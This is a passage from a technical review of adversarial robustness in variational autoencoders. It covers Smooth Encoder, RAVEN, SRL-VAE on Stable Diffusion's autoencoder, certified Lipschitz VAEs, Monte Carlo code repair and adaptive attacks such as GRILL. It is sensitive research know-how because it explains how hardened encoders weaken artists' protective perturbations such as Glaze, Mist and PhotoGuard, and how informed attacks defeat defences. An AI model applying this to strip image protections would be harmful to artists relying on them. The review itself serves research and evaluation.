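A VAE's training loss constrains the encoder only at the training images. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* that this leaves the encoder's behaviour uncontrolled everywhere else, even for images that differ from a training image by one grey level. Their training method, Smooth Encoder, attacks each training image and penalises the distance between the code distributions of the original and altered versions. The training needs no labels, so the encoder can serve many later tasks. But every training step includes a search for perturbations, and the developer must choose the type of attack in advance.

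The same group looked for a way to avoid that search. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) observed that VAEs often fail to encode their own outputs consistently. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted. Their method encodes an image as z, decodes it, encodes the result as z′, and penalises

$$\frac{\|z'-\rho z\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

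where ρ is a constant close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 in one number adds about 0.25 to the loss. A developer can apply this to a finished VAE without the original training data. Cemgil and colleagues report more robust codes on coloured digits and faces, but offer no formal guarantee. The method trains the encoder on pictures that the decoder generates, and adversarial noise often looks like nothing a decoder would produce.

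Another approach penalises derivatives directly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a 2021 survey, describes double backpropagation, in which Sun and colleagues limit how fast the reconstruction changes with the input. The survey reports much greater robustness with no loss of reconstruction quality. But the penalty acts on the product J_D J_E, so it can leave the code unstable even when the reconstruction is stable.

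### Noise-augmented training

Generating random noise takes far less computation than generating an attack, but Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* that adding noisy copies to the training set can make a VAE's codes more sensitive to noise. On MNIST, the average squared distance between the codes of a digit and its noisy copy rose from 0.89 to 3.24. A likely reason is that the VAE had to reconstruct the noise in each copy, which rewarded the encoder for recording it.

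Their method, RAVEN, keeps the noisy copies but also uses the information about which images belong together. Its prior assumes that the two codes in a pair are scattered around one hidden code, with a standard deviation of s in each number. For the encoder's means μ and μ′, this gives the penalty

$$\frac14\left(\frac{\|\mu-\mu'\|^2}{s^2}+\frac{\|\mu+\mu'\|^2}{2+s^2}\right)$$

The first part pulls the two codes together, and the second keeps them near the origin, as the ordinary prior does. Irobe and colleagues set s to 0.01 on MNIST. At that setting, a difference of 0.01 between the codes in one coordinate adds 0.25 to the penalty, and a difference of 0.1 adds 25. The average squared distance between paired codes fell to 0.53.

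In an ordinary VAE, a large β pushes the standard deviation of the encoder's noise towards 1, where the KL term is lowest. RAVEN's paired KL term is lowest at about √2 s, or 0.014 on MNIST, so a large β favours much more precise codes. This may explain why the reconstructions improved.

| | VAE | VAE with noisy copies | Smooth Encoder | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squared reconstruction error | 862 | 916 | 876 | 796 |
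| MNIST, classification accuracy | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, squared reconstruction error | 916 | 953 | 964 | 821 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classification accuracy | 76.3% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.2% |

These figures are for unaltered images. Under strong attacks, classification was more accurate with RAVEN's codes than with those of the other three models, but this advantage disappeared as the attacks weakened. The experiments used small, fully connected networks and two simple datasets, so they provide little evidence about large image generators.

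### SRL-VAE on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

Stable Diffusion's denoiser is trained on the codes of one particular encoder, so developers cannot freely rearrange the latent space without retraining the denoiser. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee et al., April 2025) presents SRL-VAE (Smooth Robust Latent VAE), which works within this limit by fine-tuning the existing encoder and leaving the decoder unchanged.

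Each training step starts with an inner attack, the ten-round output attack described earlier, with a budget of 8/255:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{MSE}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)$$

The first part is the squared pixel error, the second is the perceptual distance LPIPS, and λ sets their balance. Training then adjusts the encoder to minimise an outer loss:

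$$\alpha\Big(\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\|^2\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{MSE}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)$$

Here μ and σ are the new encoder's outputs for the *unaltered* picture, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the original encoder's. The first part, the originality loss, keeps the codes of ordinary pictures near their original positions, so existing diffusion models can still use them. The other two parts train the encoder to give an attacked picture a code that decodes to the clean picture. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.01 and trained on 100,000 pictures, which took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

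The outer loss compares only decoded pictures, not the codes of the attacked and clean pictures, so the encoder could still shift codes in directions that the decoder shrinks. These shifts could still affect an edit, because the denoiser processes the code before it is decoded. VAE-Trans, the purifying encoder of Zhao and colleagues, and the fine-tuned discrete tokenizers avoid this problem by matching codes or encoder outputs directly.

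Lee and colleagues call SRL-VAE the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs. The Smooth Encoder had already trained on attacked images five years earlier, although on much smaller models.

### Reconstruction quality after hardening

The table gives reconstruction metrics for 5,000 images from MS-COCO. SSIM is structural similarity, and rFID is the Fréchet Inception Distance between the originals and their reconstructions.

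| Encoder | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | rFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.68 dB | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| SRL-VAE | 24.46 dB | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| SRL-VAE without the originality loss | 26.55 dB | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

The gain of 0.78 dB corresponds to about 16 per cent less squared error. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where PSNR rises from 23.53 to 24.48 dB, rFID falls from 3.71 to 3.09, and LPIPS worsens slightly from 0.15 to 0.16.

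Without the originality loss (last row), pixel errors fall further, but both measures of perceptual quality get much worse, which is typical of blurring. The originality loss prevents most of this deterioration.

Lee and colleagues credit adversarial training with the better scores, but their experiment lacks a necessary control, an encoder fine-tuned for just as long with the same losses on *unaltered* pictures. The original autoencoder was trained with an adversarial loss that rewards realistic texture. SRL-VAE's fine-tuning drops this loss, and that change alone could raise PSNR.

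They also trained a new diffusion model on each encoder's codes. The Fréchet Inception Distance of the generated pictures was 91.27 with SRL-VAE and 91.54 with the original. Both scores are poor after only ten passes through ImageNet, so the comparison shows only that the new codes caused no problem early in training.

### Nightshade and protected pictures

To test poisoning, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, some of which Nightshade had altered. They used eight concept pairs, such as cakes poisoned to resemble cars. They counted an attack as successful if a model that scores how well images match text gave the generated picture less than 0.25 for its prompt. With the original encoder, even a small share of poisoned pictures was enough for the attack to succeed. With SRL-VAE, success rates stayed low, including at a perturbation budget of 15/255, almost twice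 the one used in training. If the encoder encodes a poisoned cake picture as a cake, the code matches the caption and the model doesn't learn a false association.

The second test edited 100 ImageNet pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals. A lower distance and a higher similarity mean the protection had less effect.

| Protection | Fréchet distance, original encoder | Fréchet distance, SRL-VAE | Similarity of content, original encoder | Similarity of content, SRL-VAE |
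|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, 16/255 | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist, 8/255 | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze, strongest setting | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The Fréchet distance is unreliable with only 100 pictures, but both measures favour SRL-VAE for all three protections.

Developers use the weight α to balance preserving the original encoder's codes against gaining robustness. On PhotoGuard images, the original encoder's reconstructions reached 19.7 dB, while SRL-VAE's reached 21.8 dB at α = 0.1, 27.2 dB at 0.01 and 28.4 dB at 0.001.

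### Which defences faced an informed attacker

An adaptive attack on a trained defence must at least use the defended model's own gradients.

| Defence | Attacks in the published tests | Computed on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger β | Targeted and untargeted latent attacks; steps along the top eigenvectors | Yes |
| Total correlation penalty, Seatbelt-VAE | Two kinds of latent attack and an output attack | Yes |
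| Mixup | Steps along the top five eigenvectors | Yes, but without a repeated search |
| Smooth Encoder and RAVEN, in the tests by Irobe and colleagues | Fifty rounds of projected gradient descent on the codes | Yes, but without labels |
| SRL-VAE | Nightshade, PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze | None reported |

Willetts and colleagues adapted their latent attack to Seatbelt-VAE by targeting every level at once, which worked better than targeting only the top or bottom level. They explain the small perturbations in their examples by saying that the search never moved far from the original image. But they lowered the distortion penalty to about one millionth, at which the search could have matched the codes by turning the input into the target image with almost no penalty. If it still stayed near the original, it had got stuck, as the latent attacks on DRAW probably did.

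The choice of levels can also matter more than those tests suggest, and a search that tries to match more levels can be weaker. When Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, which lacks the penalty, matching the target's codes at eight levels instead of two lowered the reconstruction's similarity to the target's from 0.65 to 0.42.

The attacks on RAVEN and the Smooth Encoder moved the code as far as possible, regardless of the effect on the classifier. An attacker who wants a wrong label would instead increase the classifier's loss. On discrete tokenizers, such attacks did far more damage than attacks that did not use labels.

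SRL-VAE protects the most widely used model but has the weakest test. Lee and colleagues perturb pictures in two random directions and plot how the code's error grows. The resulting surface is smoother than the original encoder's, but this is little evidence about the few directions an attacker would choose. The obvious experiment would be to run PhotoGuard's encoder attack with the new encoder's gradients, for many more than ten rounds, and measure the effect on both the code and the edit.

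### Whether robustness must cost fidelity

A large β inevitably lowers reconstruction quality because it limits the information in the code. Other methods avoid some or all of this loss. RAVEN improved both reconstruction and robustness on simple images, and Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues claim better generation as well as robustness for a deterministic autoencoder. These results don't fit a general rule that robustness lowers quality, but none of them shows that a high-quality image autoencoder can reconstruct images faithfully and also resist a strong adaptive attack.

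Some conflict between resisting manipulation and reconstructing images accurately is unavoidable once reconstructions are good enough. Suppose two pictures that a user might want to keep differ by eight levels in every colour value. If the encoder ignores that difference completely, both pictures get the same reconstruction, which must be wrong by at least four levels on average for one of them. The PSNR for that picture is then at most about 36 dB.

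Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, at about 24 dB, typically makes errors of 15 or 16 levels, so it is far from having to discard detail it now preserves in order to resist perturbations of 8/255. An autoencoder designed to keep film grain or skin texture would be much closer to facing that trade-off. Adversarial noise itself creates no such conflict, because nobody needs the decoder to reproduce it.

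### When a robust encoder also defeats artists' protections

A protective perturbation works only if the encoder gives very different codes to two pictures that look alike. Robust training removes this behaviour whether the perturbation is malicious or protective, so a company that hardens a generator against poisoned data also weakens its users' protections, even if it doesn't intend to.

SRL-VAE works with existing diffusion models, so someone who wants to edit protected pictures could switch to it after a few hours of training. Unlike purification, it requires no extra processing for each picture.

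Owners can respond by attacking other parts of the system. *VOID* (2026) argues that the encoder's mean output damps protective perturbations, so it tries to increase the encoder's uncertainty σ while also disrupting the guidance during denoising. SRL-VAE's originality loss fixes σ only for unaltered pictures, so σ may be a weak point. But an editor can use the mean code instead of a random draw, which would cancel the direct effect of a larger σ. Owners who know about a hardened encoder can also optimise against it and the original together, though no faint perturbation would work against a fully robust encoder.

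The same training could help people who check where pictures come from. Reconstruction-based detectors and watermark readers could use a hardened encoder without any change to the generator. Their developers would need to test it against perturbations optimised for that encoder, since a forger could obtain a copy as easily as an editor could.

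## Robustness guarantees, repair at run time and tests against informed attackers

Attacking a hardened encoder can reveal weaknesses but can't show that none remain. A mathematical guarantee can rule out all damaging perturbations up to a certain size. For classifiers, the guarantee is usually that the label stays the same. VAEs need a different definition of robustness, because almost any change to the input alters the reconstruction a little, and the encoder's noise alters it even when the input stays the same.

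### r-robustness and the local margin

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a definition that allows for both effects. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ if

$$\Pr\big[\|D(z_\delta)-D(\mu(x))\|\le r\big]>m$$

where z_δ is a random code for the altered image, and D(μ(x)) is the reference, the reconstruction from the original image's mean code. They set m to one half, so the reconstruction must be more likely than not to stay within distance r of the reference. A stricter user can raise m. The margin R(x) is the largest length for which the VAE is r-robust to every shorter perturbation of x.

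The size of the margin depends on the encoder's noise and its Jacobian. Suppose that noisy codes for the unaltered image decode to within r of the reference with probability p. A perturbation shifts the centre of these codes. In the worst case, all the codes that decode badly lie on the side towards which the centre moves. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a shift of length d then lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). To first order, an input change of length ‖δ‖ shifts the mean code by at most ‖J_μ‖_F‖δ‖, which gives

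$$R(x)\gtrsim\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu\|_F}$$

Here σ_min is the smallest noise level among the code numbers. The Frobenius norm ‖J_μ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. This step is conservative because the Jacobian's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its largest singular value.

If σ_min is 0.5, p is 0.84 and the norm is 2, the margin is about 0.25. Doubling the noise would double the margin if p stayed the same, but more noise also scatters the reconstructions. If p fell to 0.60 as a result, the margin would shrink to about 0.13 despite the doubled noise. If p is below 0.5, the VAE isn't r-robust even without an attack.

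In tests on MNIST, Camuto and colleagues added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's noise, and the measured margin grew each time. They also found that a larger β increases the noise and shrinks the Jacobian, which helps explain why raising β during training works as a defence. Penalising the Jacobian directly made the model worse at generating images.

The formula is a local approximation because the Jacobian describes the encoder only near x. For a piecewise linear network, it is exact if the margin lies within the linear piece around x, but the formula doesn't show where that piece ends. The derivation also assumes that the attack doesn't change the encoder's noise level. In attacks on 25 images per model, changes to the mean code caused most of the damage, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. A developer has to measure p and the Jacobian for each image after training,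 and so can use the formula to assess a VAE's robustness but not to set it in advance.

### Lipschitz constants and certified VAEs

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, replaced the local Jacobian with a limit that holds everywhere. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest M for which

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le M\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. A network with M = 5 can never stretch a distance more than fivefold.

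A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it can be limited by controlling each layer. During training, an iterative procedure adjusts each weight matrix until its singular values all equal 1. The activation function sorts numbers within small groups, which can't increase distances. Multiplying the output of each of the L layers by M^{1/L} then limits the network's Lipschitz constant to M. With three layers and M = 5, the factor is about 1.71.

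Their theorem compares random reconstructions of the altered and original images. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean b and its standard deviation c, then

$$\Pr\big[\|D(z_\delta)-D(z)\|\le r\big]\ge1-\frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|^2+(c\|\delta\|+2\|\sigma(x)\|)^2\big)}{r^2}$$

The large bracket is an upper bound on the average squared distance between the two codes, and the decoder can increase that squared distance by a factor of at most a². Markov's inequality turns this bound on the average into a bound on probability, since a non-negative quantity can exceed k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The theorem uses either this bound or one based on the chi-squared distribution, whichever is tighter.

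If the developer fixes the noise σ in advance, the theorem gives a margin for every possible image:

$$R\ge\frac1b\sqrt{(1-m)\Big(\frac ra\Big)^2-4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

The margin grows with the permitted output change r and shrinks with larger Lipschitz constants, more noise or a higher required probability m. If the quantity under the root is negative, this bound gives no guarantee.

Barrett and colleagues used r = 8, m = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1 in one of their MNIST experiments. With a = b = 5, the calculation is

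$$R\ge\frac15\sqrt{0.5\times1.6^2-4\times0.1^2}=\frac{\sqrt{1.24}}5\approx0.22$$

The table applies the formula to four Lipschitz constants from the tests, using the same constant for encoder and decoder. With the ten-dimensional codes from the experiments, the second bound gives a smaller margin or none in all four cases.

| Lipschitz constant of each network | Certified perturbation length | Equivalent uniform change per pixel, in levels out of 255 |
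|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

These perturbations are small. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a perturbation of length up to about 0.88 on an MNIST image, four times the largest margin in the table. The guarantee also allows large changes in the output. A typical MNIST digit is only about 9 away from an all-black image, so a reconstruction could change by 8 and lose most of the digit. With m = 0.5, almost half of the reconstructions could change by even more. Reducing r to 4 would halve the best margin to 0.11.

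To check the guarantee, Barrett and colleagues estimated the margins by attacking the model. They started with a large perturbation limit and reduced it until repeated attacks from random starting points could no longer break the robustness condition. On MNIST and clothing images, every estimated margin was larger than the certified one, often much larger. The true margin lies between the two, because a better attack could lower the estimate but not the certified margin.

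Under attack, the Lipschitz-constrained VAEs had larger average margins than an ordinary VAE, but their reconstructions got worse as the margins grew. The paper plots this decline as a fall in the log-likelihood of test images but gives no exact figures. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful, since lower values damaged reconstructions too much and higher ones gave about the same robustness as an ordinary VAE.

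The constraint also widened the mismatch between the prior and the trained codes, although a heavier KL term reduced it. The networks all had only three layers and were trained on a 2017 laptop, so the experiments don't show that the method can preserve the detail a large image generator needs.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers changes to the input. An attacker who can modify the latent code directly bypasses the encoder, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant no longer limits the damage. The decoder's constant still offers some protection, since with a = 5, changing a code by a distance of 1.6 can move the output by at most 8. But an attacker who can replace the whole code isn't limited to a change of that size.

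Leakage is also outside the guarantee, since neither membership inference nor decoding an intercepted code requires a perturbation.

Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by three levels out of 255 changes the image by a distance of about 0.33, which is larger than every margin in the table, yet few people would see the difference. A small distance between outputs can also matter a great deal, for example if a reconstruction of a medical scan omits a small lesion.

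### Repairing a code with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A developer must retrain a finished VAE to add Lipschitz constraints. Kuzina and colleagues (2022) proposed a repair that leaves the model unchanged and corrects the latent code each time the model receives an image.

The repair uses the decoder to check the encoder's work. An attacked digit still looks like the original, so a code that decodes to a different digit explains it badly. The repair starts from the encoder's code for the attacked image x_a and looks for codes with low energy:

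$$U(z)=-\log p(x_a|z)-\log p(z)$$

The first term is low when the code explains the received image well, and the second is low when the code is likely under the prior. The defender does not need the original image.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the code as a ball on a landscape whose height is U. It gives the ball a random push and follows its path in small steps, using the gradient of U. If the total energy, the ball's height plus its energy of motion, has not risen, the method accepts the end point. If the energy has risen, the method accepts the end point with a probability that falls as the rise grows, and returns to the starting point if it rejects it. After many rounds, the defender decodes the final code or passes it to a classifier.

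Kuzina and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much the distribution of repaired codes can differ from the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The bound depends on how close the Monte Carlo process is to convergence, how well the encoder approximates the true posterior, and the size of the perturbation. The perturbation term goes to zero as the perturbation does, but the theorem doesn't give the term's size for realistic perturbations.

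The table shows results for attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 0.1. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, where 1 means identical. The classifier takes the codes as input, and a separate attack targets it. For the coloured digits, one classifier predicts the digit and another predicts the colour.

| Images | Similarity: VAE | Similarity: repaired | Classifier accuracy, no attack: VAE | No attack: repaired | Attacked: VAE | Attacked: repaired |
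|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.88 | 90% | 76% | 8% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 | 0.66 | 78% | 56% | 0% | 14% |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | 0.36 | 0.96 | 100% | 42% | 4% | 16% |
| Coloured MNIST, colour | 0.36 | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 68% |

The repair was much better at restoring pictures than at restoring classifications. On coloured MNIST, the reconstructions became almost identical, but the digit classifier still failed on 84 per cent of attacked images. On unaltered images, reconstruction error improved on all three datasets, but classification of digits and clothing became much less accurate, although the paper's summary says that performance does not decrease. A likely reason is that the classifiers learned from the encoder's mean codes, while the repair gives them codes from a different distribution.

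Cemgil and colleagues' Smooth Encoder has much higher reported accuracy on coloured digits, up to 92 per cent at the same budget. Kuzina and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper with a possibly different test procedure. They suspect a mistake in the earlier results, because the reconstruction errors were about five times those of their own VAE. The comparison therefore doesn't show which defence is stronger.

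The repair also slows the model down. With 500 rounds, the small MNIST model took 0.05 seconds per image instead of 0.0001. With 1,000 rounds, NVAE took 63 seconds per CelebA face instead of 0.43. On the digit datasets, most of the benefit came within the first 100 rounds. If that also held for faces, NVAE could use 100 rounds and take 6.5 seconds per face, still about 15 times as long as without the repair.

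### When the attacker knows about the repair

The main tests assume that the attacker has the encoder and, where relevant, the classifier, but doesn't account for the repair. Kuzina and colleagues justify this by noting that the repair needs the decoder, which the attacker may not have, but an attacker targeting a published autoencoder has both the encoder and the decoder.

They also tested an informed attacker, who maximised the distance between the *repaired* codes of the altered and original images. At small budgets, the attack failed because the two reconstructions remained about as similar to each other as the two images were. At large budgets, the attacker succeeded by visibly turning one digit into another, such as a 4 into a 9, and the repair correctly moved the code to match the new digit.

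This result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the repair resists informed attacks. The Monte Carlo process takes a different random path each time, so the attacker's gradient changes between steps even if the perturbation barely moves. The researchers cite this randomness as one reason the attack is hard to optimise. Athalye and colleagues attacked random defences by averaging gradients over many runs, which reduces the noise but multiplies the computation. An attacker could also run fewer rounds of the repair while searching for a perturbation, then test the result against the full version.

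### GRILL against the repair

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested the repair with their GRILL attack, which combines output distortion with distances inside the network. The attacker knows about the repair and maximises the difference between the repaired reconstructions of the altered and original images. They again used universal perturbations and compared the best GRILL variant with the older attack that was strongest in the undefended tests.

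The table gives GRILL's largest gain in output distortion over the older attacks at any budget tested.

| Model | Largest gain without the repair | Largest gain with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 56.7% | 102.0% |
| DiffAE | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| TC-VAE | 12.7% | 35.0% |
| β-VAE | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| MAE | none | none |

On NVAE, GRILL caused about twice as much distortion as the strongest older attack in the comparison. The repair hindered both kinds of attack, so distortions were lower overall than on undefended models, but it hindered the older attacks more. The paper attributes the lack of a gain on MAE to the repair's poor fit with that model's deterministic codes.

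GRILL can show a large percentage gain over an older attack even when the repair works. Suppose the repair cuts the older attack's distortion from 10 to 2 and GRILL's from 11 to 4. GRILL's gain over the older attack rises from 10 to 100 per cent, although the repair removes almost two-thirds of GRILL's distortion. To judge the defence, a developer needs the distortion from the best available attack with and without the repair, as well as the gap between attacks.

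The β-VAE result is the most informative about why the older attacks struggled. The β-VAE's layers have no very small singular values, so the repair itself may be weakening or scrambling the gradient. GRILL's objective includes distances measured inside the encoder, before the repair begins, so the attack still has a usable direction when the gradient through the Monte Carlo process is poor. The published comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

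The choice of rival attacks may also favour GRILL, because the attack that works best on an undefended model may not work best against the repair. The same applies to GRILL's variants, and an attacker with enough time would try every variant on the defended model. The figures are also the largest gains across the budgets, so they don't show GRILL's usual advantage.

Even with these reservations, an evaluation that used only the older attacks would have overstated the protection on four of the five models. Before trusting such a score, a developer can check whether the attack's search was too weak. One warning sign is an informed attack that does less damage than one that ignores the defence, because the informed attacker can always reuse the other attack's perturbation. Another is damage that doesn't grow with the budget, as happened with the fine-tuned tokenizers.

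A stronger attack on a certified VAE can lower the estimated margin towards the certified margin, but not below it. The Monte Carlo repair has no such lower limit at realistic budgets, so a stronger attack might still remove all the protection measured so far.
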